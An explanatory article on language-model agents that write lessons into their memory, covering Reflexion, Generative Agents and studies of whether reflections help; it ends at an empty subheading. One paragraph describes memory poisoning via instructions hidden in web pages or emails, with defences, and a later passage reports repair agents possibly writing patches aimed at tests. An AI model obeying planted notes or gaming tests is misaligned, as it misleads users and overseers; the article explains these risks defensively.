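# Lessons That Language-Model Agents Write into Their Own Memory

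## What it means for an agent to write its own lessons

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses the next action, such as running a command, opening a page or sending a message. Since 2023 researchers have built agents that also review what they did, write down a conclusion in plain words, and read it before they act again. The practice has since reached commercial products. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), an announcement from Claude's maker, Anthropic, introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and edits the agent's notes. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the process merges duplicate notes, replaces stale ones, and adds "new insights", which are conclusions and can be wrong even when every fact behind them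 is right.

### Why an agent has to write things down

A language model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to predict what text comes next. Developers of most agents don't change the weights after training because, as *Memento-Skills* (2026) explains, repeated retraining takes large amounts of data and computing power. The paper adds that if the weights stay fixed, anything the agent learns on the job has to reach the model through its input. A few research systems work differently, such as *ReTTT* (2026), which writes experience into temporary weights during a task.

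The model's input is limited by its context window, which holds all the text the model can refer to while it writes a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and says that current models have windows of up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). That is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. An agent can still fill the window, since every file it opens and every reply from a tool goes into it. Accuracy and recall also decline as the text grows. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) adds that models tend to lose information in the middle of a long input, that rereading a whole history at every turn is slow and expensive, and that something still has to decide which old facts are out of date.

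A new session starts with an empty context window. Unless the software puts earlier text back in, the model has only its weights to work from. Anthropic uses the term "written memory" for the remedy, in which Claude writes a note in one conversation and the software inserts it at the start of the next.

### Act, be evaluated, reflect, store, retrieve, act again

In an invented example, an agent works in a simulated house by typing short commands, and the simulator answers each one with a line of text. Its task is to examine a letter under the reading lamp, which stands on the desk in the study. (The lamp comes from a run that Shinn, Berman and colleagues printed in *Reflexion* (2023), an early design in which the agent writes a lesson after each failed attempt.) The agent picks up the letter in the hall, carries it to the kitchen table, types "use lamp", and reads "Nothing happens." It keeps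 trying, with the same result, until the attempt runs out of steps. Nobody told the agent that an object in the simulator responds only to someone standing beside it.

From there the loop runs as follows.

1. The agent has acted, and the software has logged every command and every reply. This log is the *record*; research papers also call it a trajectory.
2. An *evaluator* judges the attempt. Here the simulator checks whether the agent examined the letter, and reports a failure. Elsewhere the evaluator may be a suite of software tests, a fixed rule, or a language model, sometimes the same model that made the attempt.
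3. In the *reflection* step the model reads the record and the verdict and writes a *lesson*: "Stand beside the lamp before using it."
4. The software saves the lesson in the *store*, a file or database outside the model's weights.
5. Before the next attempt comes *retrieval*, the choice of which stored texts to place in the context window. With one lesson there is nothing to choose. With thousands, the software usually searches for the entries that most resemble the task at hand.
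6. The agent reads the lesson, carries the letter to the study, stands at the desk and types "use lamp". The lamp comes on.

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the loop as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t\big)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

In the upper equation, the model π with weights θ takes the current input x, whatever the retrieval step R selects from the store M, and the agent's goals g, and produces an action a. In the lower equation, an update step U takes the old store, the input, the action, the environment's response o and any score r, and produces the new store. The subscript t counts steps. It appears on M but not on θ because the store changes while the model's weights stay fixed, so a lesson can affect the second attempt only if R retrieves it for the model.

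Designs differ in when these steps run and how much of the store they touch. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) observes that some agents retrieve once, at the start of a task, while others keep retrieving as they work. One store can be used within a single task or across many. Some agents add one lesson at a time to a growing list. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), which describes a design for agents that control robots, instead lets the model replace the entire store after each attempt, as long as the new version fits in 32 kilobytes.

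### Record, lesson and higher-level belief

Some texts in an agent's memory store record what happened more directly than others. For example, "I used the lamp and nothing happened" is a record of events in the agent's own words. It may leave out details, such as where the agent was standing, but the agent can write it without any theory about lamps.

The lesson "Stand beside the lamp before using it" assumes that the attempt failed because the agent was too far away. But the simulator replied only "Nothing happens", which a dead bulb, a pulled plug or an unfamiliar command could also have produced. The lesson also generalizes from one attempt to every later one.

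Philosophers use the term abduction, or inference to the best explanation, for reasoning from an outcome to its most likely cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) describes it as ampliative, meaning that the conclusion goes beyond what the premises contain. A new fact can undermine such a conclusion even if all the old facts still hold. If the log also showed the hall light going out a minute earlier, a power cut would explain the failure better than distance does. Abduction also compares only the explanations that somebody has thought of, so the chosen one may be merely "the best of a bad lot", a phrase the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. An agent that never considers the plug cannot conclude that it caused the failure. An agent's list of explanations may be short to begin with. *CoMem* (2026) notes that in Reflexion the model that failed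 also writes the reflections, and that these tend to restate one explanation over repeated attempts.

"I am careless about where I stand" is a *higher-level belief*, a generalisation that the agent infers from several memories. Suppose the store also holds failed attempts to open the fridge from the hall and to fill a cup from across the kitchen. The agent then infers a lasting trait from three events. The belief also includes a reproach that the agent doesn't deserve, since carelessness means neglecting something one could have known, and the agent had no way of knowing the simulator's rule. It also applies much more widely than the lesson, which matters when there is a lamp to use. The agent could apply a belief about its own carelessness to almost any task, for instance by checking every move twice. Such beliefs can be about others too. In Generative Agents, the simulated town of 2023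 that Du describes, the characters wrote them about their neighbours.

Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, make nearly the same distinctions under other names. Their "storage" keeps each run as it happened, their "reflection" turns one run into a corrected or annotated entry, and their "experience" extracts general rules from many similar runs. Since a lesson may rest on one record or several, the term covers their "reflection" and part of their "experience". They see an advantage in reflection because the new entry stands independently of the original run and leaves out its noise. But the entry can also leave out the evidence. An agent that retrieves "Stand beside the lamp before using it" cannot tell whether the instruction is based on thirty attempts or one.

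### Three tests of a lesson

Comparing a lesson with the log shows whether the record supports it. If the log can't settle whether the lesson is true, someone has to read the simulator's code or try the lamp from different spots. Finding out whether the lesson improves later results takes further attempts and something to compare them with. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, recommends comparing the agent with an identical version whose memory the operator wipes between tasks. That version's score on the same tasks is the *no-memory baseline*. Without it, a success on the second attempt proves little, because the agent might have succeeded without the lesson.

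Du likewise lists utility (does memory improve the outcome?) and faithfulness (is the recalled information accurate and current?) as separate design goals. In the lamp example, these two questions have different answers.

| Lesson in the store | The facts of the house | Does the record support it? | Is it true? | Does it improve later results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stand beside the lamp before using it", after one failure | Objects respond only to someone beside them | Weakly; other causes fit as well | Yes | Yes |
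| "Lay the letter under the lamp before using it", after the same failure | The position of the letter makes no difference | Weakly; other causes fit as well | No | Yes, for letters |
| "The reading lamp does not work", after the agent tried it from the desk with three different commands | The power was off for an hour | Yes | No | No; the agent avoids a working lamp |
| "The reading lamp is on the study desk" | So it is | Yes | Yes | No; the agent finds the lamp in one command anyway |

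The lesson about where to stand and the lesson about where to lay the letter come from the same record and fit it equally well. Both also lead to success next time, because the agent has to walk up to the lamp to lay a letter under it. Repeating the task will therefore never show which lesson is false, but a different task might. Suppose the owner wants light in the study for a guest. An agent relying on the lesson about the letter has no letter to lay down, types "use lamp" from the doorway, and fails.

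The agent's method for reaching "The reading lamp does not work" is hard to fault. It stood in the right place and varied its commands, but its log had no trace of the power cut. A careful person with the same log would probably have written the same sentence. Lorica describes every note as a prediction that something will matter later. The note about the lamp's location is accurate, but that prediction fails, and the note takes up room in the context window each time the agent retrieves it.

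### Wrong answers, wrong lessons and planted notes

A false lesson that an agent saves to its memory returns in later conversations, whereas a chatbot's error, such as a false date, often ends with the conversation. Claude Code, a programming agent, keeps an index of notes that Claude has written for itself. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software loads up to the first 200 lines of this index into every new conversation, and the notes stay until the user or Claude edits or deletes them.

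A lesson in the store also affects what the agent does, and therefore what its next record can contain. If the store says "The reading lamp does not work", the agent stops trying the lamp. When the power returns, the agent doesn't find out, so no record contradicts the lesson. Du calls this self-reinforcing error and considers it the central risk of reflective memory. One false lesson can also lead to others. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, the reflection step takes both the previous store and the new record as input. In a design like that, a later reflection could add "The study is too dark for reading" based on the false lesson about the lamp.

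False text can also reach a store from outside. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page or an email, which the agent reads and saves as a note that later sessions treat as trusted memory. Developers can defend against this by giving the agent read-only access to the store while it handles outside material. Claude Code also asks the user for approval before it loads instruction files that a shared project imports from outside its own folder. Anthropic says it does this because of the risk from files that other people have added to the project.

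Checks of that kind don't catch a wrong lesson that the agent wrote from its own record, through the channel designed for that purpose, because the lesson contains no foreign text to detect. To catch it, someone has to go back to the record or try the lamp again. The hardest case to classify is one in which an outsider tampers with the evidence and the agent writes the text. For example, a visitor who unplugs the lamp before the agent arrives can cause it to store the lesson "The reading lamp does not work."

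## Reflexion: a lesson from each failed attempt

In Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, an agent repeats the same task and writes itself a lesson after each failure. The software resets the task between attempts, so a lamp that was on the desk the first time is there the second time too. Keeping the task the same makes it easier to see what a written lesson adds to the second try. The design is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), for example, rebuilds it for agents that control household devices.

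### Actor, Evaluator and Self-Reflection model

Reflexion has three components. The *Actor* is a language model that reads the task and the store and chooses actions. The *Evaluator* scores the attempt. The *Self-Reflection model* is a language model that reads the record and the score, then writes down what went wrong and what to do instead. For attempt number t, the steps are:

$$\tau_t \sim \pi_\theta, \qquad r_t = M_e(\tau_t), \qquad sr_t = M_{sr}(\tau_t, r_t, mem)$$

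The Actor produces a trajectory τ, and the Evaluator M_e gives it a score r, often just pass or fail. The Self-Reflection model M_sr uses the trajectory, the score and the store *mem* to write the reflection *sr*, which the software appends to the store. In Du's equations θ stood for the model's weights alone, but Shinn and colleagues use it for the Actor together with its store. Under their definition, the agent's policy (its way of choosing actions) changes with every new reflection, while the weights stay the same.

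The store holds at most one to three reflections because the models of 2023 had small context windows. Shinn and colleagues kept three for household tasks and question answering, and one for programming. With a limit of three, an agent starting its fifth attempt no longer sees what it wrote after the first, unless a later reflection repeated it.

The loop ends when the Evaluator passes an attempt or the attempts run out. The published pseudocode gets this slightly wrong. Its condition for continuing is "not pass or t < max trials", and because of the "or", an agent that never succeeded would never stop. In the question-answering runs, the agent gave up on a question after three failures in a row.

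The Evaluator therefore both decides when to stop and supplies part of the evidence for the reflection. If it accepts a wrong answer, the agent stops too early. If it rejects a correct one, the Self-Reflection model has to explain a mistake that the Actor didn't make.

### Reinforcement in words

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its weights so that rewarded actions become more likely. Shinn and colleagues call their method "verbal reinforcement" because short written advice replaces that adjustment. They compare the advice to a gradient, which is used in training to determine the direction in which to change each weight.

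Both methods face the credit-assignment problem, which *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) defines as determining what each action contributed to an outcome. An agent may issue thirty commands and receive a single "fail" at the end. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky described the difficulty in 1961: "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions" (quoted in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

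*Hindsight-DICE* (2023) gives a simple example. An agent crosses a grid, loses points for walking through fire, then gains some for picking up a diamond, and ends with a negative total. A typical training method discourages every action along the way, especially the latest ones. So it discourages picking up the diamond more than walking into the fire.

A language model that reads the record can, in principle, do better, because it can see that the fire lowered the score and the diamond raised it. In the ideal case Shinn and colleagues describe, an early action leads to two later mistakes, and the model identifies that action in its reflection and proposes a replacement. But the algorithm does not check that the model has picked the right action. Training by reward usually spreads its corrections over many attempts, so blaming the wrong action once has a limited effect, whereas a model writing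 a reflection can put all the blame on one step after a single failure. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the model's ability to evaluate itself and has no formal guarantee of success.

### The test tasks

- **ALFWorld** simulates a household in text, with tasks such as finding a spatula in a drawer or chilling a tomato in the fridge.
- **HotpotQA** asks questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. An answer counts if it matches the correct one exactly, apart from capitals, punctuation and articles, as *MAR* (2025) explains.
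- **HumanEval** asks for short Python functions that match a written description. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of problems for which the one submitted solution passes every hidden test.
- **WebShop** is a simulated online shop in which the agent must find and buy a product that fits a customer's request.

Shinn and colleagues also used MBPP, another collection of short programming problems, and 40 hard problems from the programming site LeetCode.

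The Evaluator differed from task to task. In HotpotQA, it compared the agent's answer with the correct one. In programming, the model wrote up to six tests, and the software ran them. The ALFWorld simulator reports only whether the task is complete, so Shinn and colleagues added a rule to detect when the agent was stuck. If the agent repeated a command and got the same reply more than three times, or used more than 30 commands, the software ended the attempt and prompted the model for a reflection. In the comparison runs, the software reset the house at the same point, and the agent started again without a reflection. Both agents could therefore try again, which makes the comparison fairer than one between a single attempt and several.

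### What improved

With the rule for detecting a stuck agent, Reflexion completed 130 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. The agent without reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds and ended about 22 percentage points lower. According to Shinn and colleagues, a common error in its failed attempts was to act as if it were holding an object it had never picked up, and reflections eliminated almost all of these errors.

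The HumanEval result attracted the most attention, because 91% was a record at the time. The table gives it alongside the others.

| Task and model | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python, GPT-4 | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest problems in Rust, GPT-4 | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| MBPP, Python, GPT-4 | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| MBPP, Rust, GPT-4 | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| LeetCode, 40 hard problems, GPT-4 | 7.5% | 15.0% |
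| HumanEval, Python, StarChat-beta | 26% | 26% |
| HotpotQA, agent searches Wikipedia, GPT-4 | 39% | 51% |
| HotpotQA, relevant text supplied, GPT-4 | 68% | 80% |

These scores no longer stand out. In *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), a model with only 7 billion weights reached 96.1% on ALFWorld after reinforcement learning, about the same as Reflexion's 97% (130 of 134 tasks). The comparison between agents with and without reflections is still useful.

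On HotpotQA, Shinn and colleagues also tested whether an agent needs a written lesson or can simply reread its last attempt. They gave one agent the relevant text and the record of its latest attempt. Adding a written reflection raised the score by another 8 points, or eight questions in a sample of 100.

### Where reflection failed to help

Shinn and colleagues removed one part of the agent at a time and tested it on 50 Rust problems. The full agent, which used both tests and written reflections, scored 68%. When it ran tests and saw the errors but wrote no reflections, it scored 60%, the same as GPT-4 with a single try. Its score fell to 52% when it wrote reflections without running tests. Shinn and colleagues explain that this agent couldn't tell whether its program already worked, so it kept revising and damaged correct programs. These results are some of the best evidence in the paper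 that the written explanation matters, though each 8-point difference is four problems and could change in a repeat run.

On MBPP in Python, Reflexion scored 3 points lower than GPT-4 did with one try. Shinn and colleagues attribute this to the tests that the agent wrote. If a wrong program passes all of them, the agent stops revising and submits it. Of the submissions that passed all of the agent's tests, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

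That explains why Reflexion gained little on MBPP, but it doesn't fully explain a loss. An agent that stops after its first program should do about as well as one that writes only one program. Chance aside, the agent can only have scored lower by replacing correct programs with wrong ones. It had many opportunities to do this, since 59% of the MBPP submissions that failed the agent's own tests were correct, compared with 40% on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues regard such false alarms as less harmful than false passes because the agent may notice that the test is at fault and keep its program, but the MBPP score suggests that it often didn't do so.

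Shinn and colleagues ran 100 shopping requests in WebShop and stopped after four rounds because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections were unhelpful. They think the agent didn't vary its approach enough for the shop's search engine, which works best with precise and varied queries. This is less of a problem in ALFWorld, where the agent can see which actions are possible. In *Retroformer* (2023), training the model that writes the reflections helped only a little, improving the agent's WebShop success rate by 4% with four retries.

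Newer models have changed the results, some for the better and some for the worse. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to six attempts at each of 100 WebShop requests. Compared with retrying without memory, Reflexion raised success from 39% to 55% with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, but lowered it from 50% to 46% with GLM-4.7-FlashX.

The model's ability mattered in 2023 as well. StarChat-beta, a much weaker model than GPT-4, averaged 26% on HumanEval over eight runs, both with and without Reflexion. Shinn and colleagues concluded that only stronger models can work out useful corrections to their own mistakes.

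### The mug and the desk lamp

The lamp in the earlier example comes from an ALFWorld run that Shinn and colleagues print in detail. The agent's task is to "examine the mug with the desklamp" in a room with two desks, six drawers, six shelves and a few other places to look. It starts with the drawers, then goes to desk 1, where it sees both a mug and a desk lamp. It picks up the mug.

One more command, "use desklamp 1", would now have completed the task. But the agent writes that it must next find a lamp, and it tries to go to desk 1, where it already is. The simulator returns "Nothing happens." The agent then goes to desk 2, which holds an alarm clock, a bowl, another mug and some pencils, but no lamp. It writes that it has found the lamp, types "use desklamp 1" twice, gets "Nothing happens" both times, and fails the task.

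In its reflection, the agent concludes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and it notes that the lamp is on desk 1. It then plans to go to desk 1, find the lamp, look for the mug and examine it.

On the second attempt, the agent goes to desk 1, takes the mug, uses the lamp and succeeds. Shinn and colleagues present this as the agent recognizing its mistake and correcting its reasoning. The agent was clearly right about the lamp's location, since it had seen the lamp there. But its diagnosis of the failure is doubtful, because it had reached the right desk with the mug in hand despite the order of its search. It failed because it overlooked a lamp in the simulator's last description of the desk, and then imagined one on a desk that had none.

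The second attempt doesn't follow the diagnosis either. The agent still takes the mug before it turns to the lamp, and in its written reasoning it still plans to find a mug and then a lamp. But this time it goes straight to desk 1 and uses the lamp there.

An agent that followed the diagnosis would probably have succeeded too. It would have looked for the lamp first, stopped at desk 1, and found the mug there too. But the agent had overlooked the lamp while searching for the mug, and the advice doesn't address that lapse. An agent searching for the lamp first could miss the mug in the same way.

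A reflection that Shinn and colleagues print from HotpotQA is worse. The question asks for the best-known role on the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!* of an actor who also appeared in the film *Grown-Ups*. In the failed attempt the agent looks up Gorden Kaye, who wasn't in the film's cast. In the successful one it looks up Sam Kelly, who was. Yet the reflection recommends searching for Gorden Kaye, which is exactly what had led to the wrong answer. (Shinn and colleagues published their logs, in which Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, later found many more mistaken reflections.)

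### Which part did the work?

A researcher could split the mug reflection in two. One agent would read only that the lamp is on desk 1, another only that it should look for the lamp before the mug, and a third would start again with neither. Shinn and colleagues didn't run this experiment, but there is good reason to expect the location to matter most. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent in ALFWorld learns what a container or surface holds only by going there or opening it. An agent that remembers where things are can skip much of the search. Shinn and colleagues list this as one of the two main ways memory helped, along with helping the agent find an early mistake.

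Agents sometimes improve just by trying again, without reflections. This did not happen in the 2023 HotpotQA runs, where agents without reflections never correctly answered a question they had first got wrong, even though the researchers set the model to vary its answers. Bai and colleagues got a different result with GPT-4o-mini. Their agent without memory rose from 36% on the first attempt to 50% after five, while the agent that always saw its reflections finished at 49%. On ALFWorld, after six attempts, the figures were 74.6% without reflections and 76.1% with them.

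However, the two ALFWorld agents succeeded on different tasks. The agent with reflections solved 15 that the other missed, and missed 13 that the other solved. So the reflections had an effect, but they hurt nearly as often as they helped. When Bai and colleagues hid the reflections before a randomly chosen quarter of the retries, success rose to 81.3%. They suggest that a reflection can commit the agent to one explanation of its failure when the agent would have done better by starting fresh.

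Results on HumanEval give similar grounds for caution. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, reran Reflexion and compared it with a method that asked the model again, up to five times, whenever its program failed the example tests in the problem description. A version of this method that added a little more randomness with each retry was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents they tested, and Reflexion cost over 50% more. Potamitis and Arora (2025), in *Are Retrials All You Need?*, found that simple prompting with retries gave better results than Reflexion for the same money, but they expected Reflexion to overtake it on HumanEval with a larger budget.

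In HotpotQA, being told that the last answer was wrong can also be a strong hint. One example question in the paper asks whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been a member of more bands. The agent answers Doherty, and the Evaluator marks this as wrong. On the next attempt the agent counts seven bands for each man and answers Craig, which the Evaluator accepts. With only two names to choose from, the agent needed no better information about either musician. An agent that rereads its last attempt also sees its old answer, so the 8-point gain over that agent is stronger evidence that written reflections help than the gain over a plain retry.

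Ye, Zhou and colleagues did not find the same advantage in a more recent experiment, reported in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026). They took 181 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 mini to fix bugs in real Python projects and retried each one under several conditions. Plain retries succeeded 29.8% of the time, compared with 39.2% when the agent read a shortened transcript of the failure and 37.2% when it read a lesson written from that transcript. None of the gains over a plain retry was statistically significant, and the data are compatible with a success rate for lessons anywhere from about 9 percentage points lower than for transcripts to 5 points higher.

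Ye and colleagues also tested a bare notice that the last attempt had failed, which made no significant difference. In a rerun with the same model, the transcript beat the notice by 12.2 points, so the transcript's details seem to have helped. But among successful retries, only 3 of the 67 that had read the lesson broke other tests in the project, compared with 11 of the 71 that had read the transcript. Ye and colleagues suggest that agents that see exactly how a program failed its tests may write patches aimed at those tests.

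Advice can also help without identifying the cause of a failure. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) studied a small model that writes programs for a simulated robot arm. After each failure, their software looked up a standard instruction for that type of error, such as to lift the object after grasping it. Within five retries, the model recovered from 85.3% of its initial failures, compared with 68.3% without advice. It recovered from 86.1% when the researchers instead supplied instructions from other failures at the same task, preferably of a different type. One fixed instruction per task worked equally well. The model apparently needed general guidance about the task, and matching that guidance to the latest error had no measurable benefit. In an earlier test, when the model wrote its own critiques, it recovered only 56.0% of the time, less often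 than with plain retries.

Reflection appears to help most when the feedback already identifies the problem. In *DecompGym* (2026), agents design algorithms that break large problems into smaller ones, and an audit rejects methods that don't meet its rules, mostly because the agent claims without proof that its solution is the best possible. After such a rejection, agents that reflected passed the audit on their next attempt in 42 of 44 cases, compared with 40 of 101 for agents that started afresh. Those starting afresh saw only the original task, so access to the audit's objection may account for much of the difference. Given ten attempts, they solved 963 of 972 cases, nearly as many as the 970 solved with reflection. Reflection helped much less when agents learned only that a result had missed its target. GPT-6 Luna, which failed mostly in this way, solved 75 of 81 problems within three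 attempts with reflection and 76 without it.

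## Generative agents: from observations to beliefs about oneself and others

Unlike Reflexion agents, which reflect after an Evaluator rejects their work, the agents in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) reflect without any task to pass or fail. The 25 characters live in Smallville, a simulated town that resembles the video game *The Sims*, where they cook breakfast, go to work and chat with their neighbours. Their reflections are mostly higher-level beliefs, such as what a character cares about or how two people get on. The simulator cannot check whether these beliefs are right.

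The researchers wrote one paragraph about each character, which the software splits into separate memories. John Lin, who works at the pharmacy, starts out believing that he loves to help people and that his neighbour Sam Moore is kind. He has to infer the rest from what he sees and hears. All the characters ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of ChatGPT.

### The memory stream and its retrieval score

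Each character has a *memory stream*, a list of entries in plain language. Each entry includes the times when the software created and last retrieved it. The most basic entries are observations, such as "The refrigerator is empty." Plans and reflections go into the same list.

The full stream was too long for the model's context window, and summarizing all of it worked badly. Park and colleagues tried such a summary with Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café. When asked what she was passionate about, she talked about collaboration and cleanliness. When the model received a selection of her memories instead, she mentioned making people feel welcome and planning events such as her Valentine's Day party.

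To make the selection, the software scores every entry in three ways.

- **Recency** starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the software last retrieved the entry. At that rate an entry takes almost six days to lose half its recency.
- **Importance** is a whole number from 1 to 10. The model assigns it when the entry is new, in reply to a prompt that asks how poignant the event is. Cleaning up a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.
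- **Relevance** depends on the question or situation at hand. The model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software then computes the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is higher the more closely they point in the same direction.

The software rescales each score so that the lowest value in the stream becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds the three together with equal weight:

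$$\text{score} = \hat{s}_{\text{recency}} + \hat{s}_{\text{importance}} + \hat{s}_{\text{relevance}}, \qquad \hat{s} = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

The entries with the highest totals go into the context window, as many as fit. The table shows an example with invented numbers, using a stream of four entries and the question of what Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, is passionate about. Each cell gives the raw score followed by the rescaled score.

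| Entry | Hours since last retrieval or creation | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification" (a reflection) | 10 | 0.951 → 0.49 | 7 → 0.75 | 0.90 → 1.00 | 2.24 |
| "Klaus is reading a book on gentrification" | 10 | 0.951 → 0.49 | 3 → 0.25 | 0.80 → 0.75 | 1.49 |
| "Maria invited Klaus to a party" | 20 | 0.905 → 0.00 | 9 → 1.00 | 0.60 → 0.25 | 1.25 |
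| "A desk at the library is unoccupied" | 0 | 1.000 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.50 → 0.00 | 1.00 |

The reflection scores higher than the observation it came from. Their recency scores are equal because the software had to retrieve the observation to write the reflection, so both have the same last-access time. The reflection scores higher on importance because dedication sounds more important than reading a book, and on relevance because it is already worded like an answer to the question. If the context window has room for only one entry, the model gets the conclusion without the evidence. That retrieval also updates the reflection's last-access time but not the observation's, so the gap between their scores will be wider next time.

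None of the three scores measures whether an entry is true. A moving but false belief can outrank a dull and correct observation.

### How a character writes a reflection

Reflection in Smallville follows a fixed procedure.

1. The software adds up the importance of the latest events. When the sum exceeds 150, the character reflects. If events average 3 points, that takes about 50 of them. In practice the characters reflected two or three times a day.
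2. The model reads the 100 latest entries in the stream and proposes the three most salient high-level questions that they could answer. For Klaus, it asked which topic he is passionate about and what his relationship with Maria Lopez, another student, is like.
3. The software uses each question as a search query and retrieves the entries with the highest scores. These can include earlier reflections.
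4. The model reads the retrieved entries as a numbered list and writes five "high-level insights", each with the numbers of the entries it is based on. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, and it cited entries 1, 2, 8 and 15.
5. The software saves each insight in the memory stream, with pointers to the cited entries.

*The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (Feng, Feng and Qin, 2023) describes both of the model's steps as summarization: the three questions condense the 100 entries, and the insights are a summary with citations. This is a fair account of the procedure, but the insights can go beyond restating what the entries contain. An entry about reading a book doesn't mention dedication, for example, so the model has to supply that motive.

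The agent saves its insights back to the memory stream, so a later reflection can build on an earlier one. Park and colleagues draw the result as a tree, with observations as the leaves and more abstract beliefs further up. Their example tree leads up to Klaus's belief that he is highly dedicated to his research.

Part of the path is visible in the entries they print. One observation is that Klaus "is reading a book on gentrification". In the numbered list, entry 2 states that he "enjoys reading" such a book, and Park and colleagues explain that this is an earlier reflection. The belief in his dedication cites entry 2. So Klaus has gone from reading to enjoying to being dedicated, and he observed only the reading. If the original observation is also among the cited entries, the same afternoon with the same book counts twice. (The paper prints only the first three entries on the list, so readers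 can't check.)

Such beliefs improve the characters' behaviour. When a user asked Klaus to choose one acquaintance to spend an hour with, the version of him without reflections chose Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour, because they met most often, though only in passing. The version with reflections chose Maria because they both care about research.

### Consistent with a belief, or evidence for it?

A citation shows which entries the model named as its reasons. Du expects that requiring the model to cite specific events makes baseless generalizations less likely, and it gives a human reviewer something to check. He adds that the cited events may be unrepresentative. Even typical events don't support a belief if they would have happened whether or not it was true.

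In the paper's account of planning, Klaus also has a deadline coming up. A student who finds gentrification boring but needs a good grade would write the paper, read the book and talk to the librarian that week too. Call the dedicated student D and the student who only wants the grade G. Bayes' rule gives the effect of an observation E on the odds between them:

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(G \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(G)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid G)}$$

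Suppose that before a deadline either student would spend nine afternoons out of ten in the library. Then the last fraction is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and seeing Klaus in the library does not change the odds, whether the memory holds four such entries or forty. Now suppose Klaus returns to the library the day after he hands in the paper, which the dedicated student would do with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.1. That one observation multiplies the odds by six.

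The prompt in step 4 requires the model to say what it can infer from the statements, but not what else could explain them or which future event would settle the matter. A list of four citations therefore doesn't show whether the entries favour dedication over other explanations or are merely consistent with it.

In Smallville, Klaus has no motives apart from those the software gives him. The software regularly retrieves memories about a character's "core characteristics", has the model summarize them, and uses the summary to plan the character's day. Once the stream contains the belief that Klaus is dedicated, his plans may well send him to the library after the deadline too. The belief would then be true, but only because he had already adopted it. Klaus's beliefs about other people don't have this effect. If he wrongly concludes that Maria loves her research, nothing in his memory stream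 changes what she does.

### The believability study

Park and colleagues evaluated the characters by interviewing them after two game days. The questions covered self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions to surprises, and reflection. For each character, a crowdworker also watched a replay of its life, inspected its memory stream, and answered the questions in the character's voice.

One hundred other participants each watched a replay of one character and could look through its memory stream. They then judged answers to one question from each category, ranking five answers per question from most to least believable. Four of the answers came from versions of the agent and one from the crowdworker. Park and colleagues turned the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Xbox Live uses to rate players.

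| Who answered | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 29.89 |
| Agent without reflections | 26.88 |
| Agent without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 |
| Agent without reflections, plans or observations | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the two lowest ratings. Under TrueSkill's default settings, the three-point gap between the full agent and the one without reflections means judges would prefer the full agent about seven times in ten. Park and colleagues report that the full agent beat the version with no memories by eight standard deviations, but this figure depends partly on the number of judges, because the uncertainty of the ratings shrinks as more take part.

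All four versions drew on the same two days, which the character had lived through with its reflections switched on. The software hid the reflections only during the interview, so the study measures what stored beliefs add to an answer. It didn't test two days lived without reflections, which Park and colleagues expect would have widened the gap.

The judges ranked answers by believability, and a believable answer can be false. Without reflections, Maria said she didn't know what Wolfgang would like for his birthday. With them, she confidently proposed books or software for mathematical music composition, citing his interest in the subject. The second answer sounds more like one a friend would give, so a judge could reasonably have preferred it without checking whether Wolfgang cared about the subject.

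Park and colleagues checked some facts in a separate part of the study. Over the two days, the number of characters who knew that Sam was running for mayor rose from one to eight, and the number who knew about Isabella's party rose from one to thirteen. The researchers traced each claim to a conversation in the character's memory stream and found none that was made up. Of the characters' 453 answers about whether they knew one another, six were false. These are good results, but they concern what characters said and whom they met, and the paper reports no similar check on the reflections.

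### Embellished memories and borrowed interests

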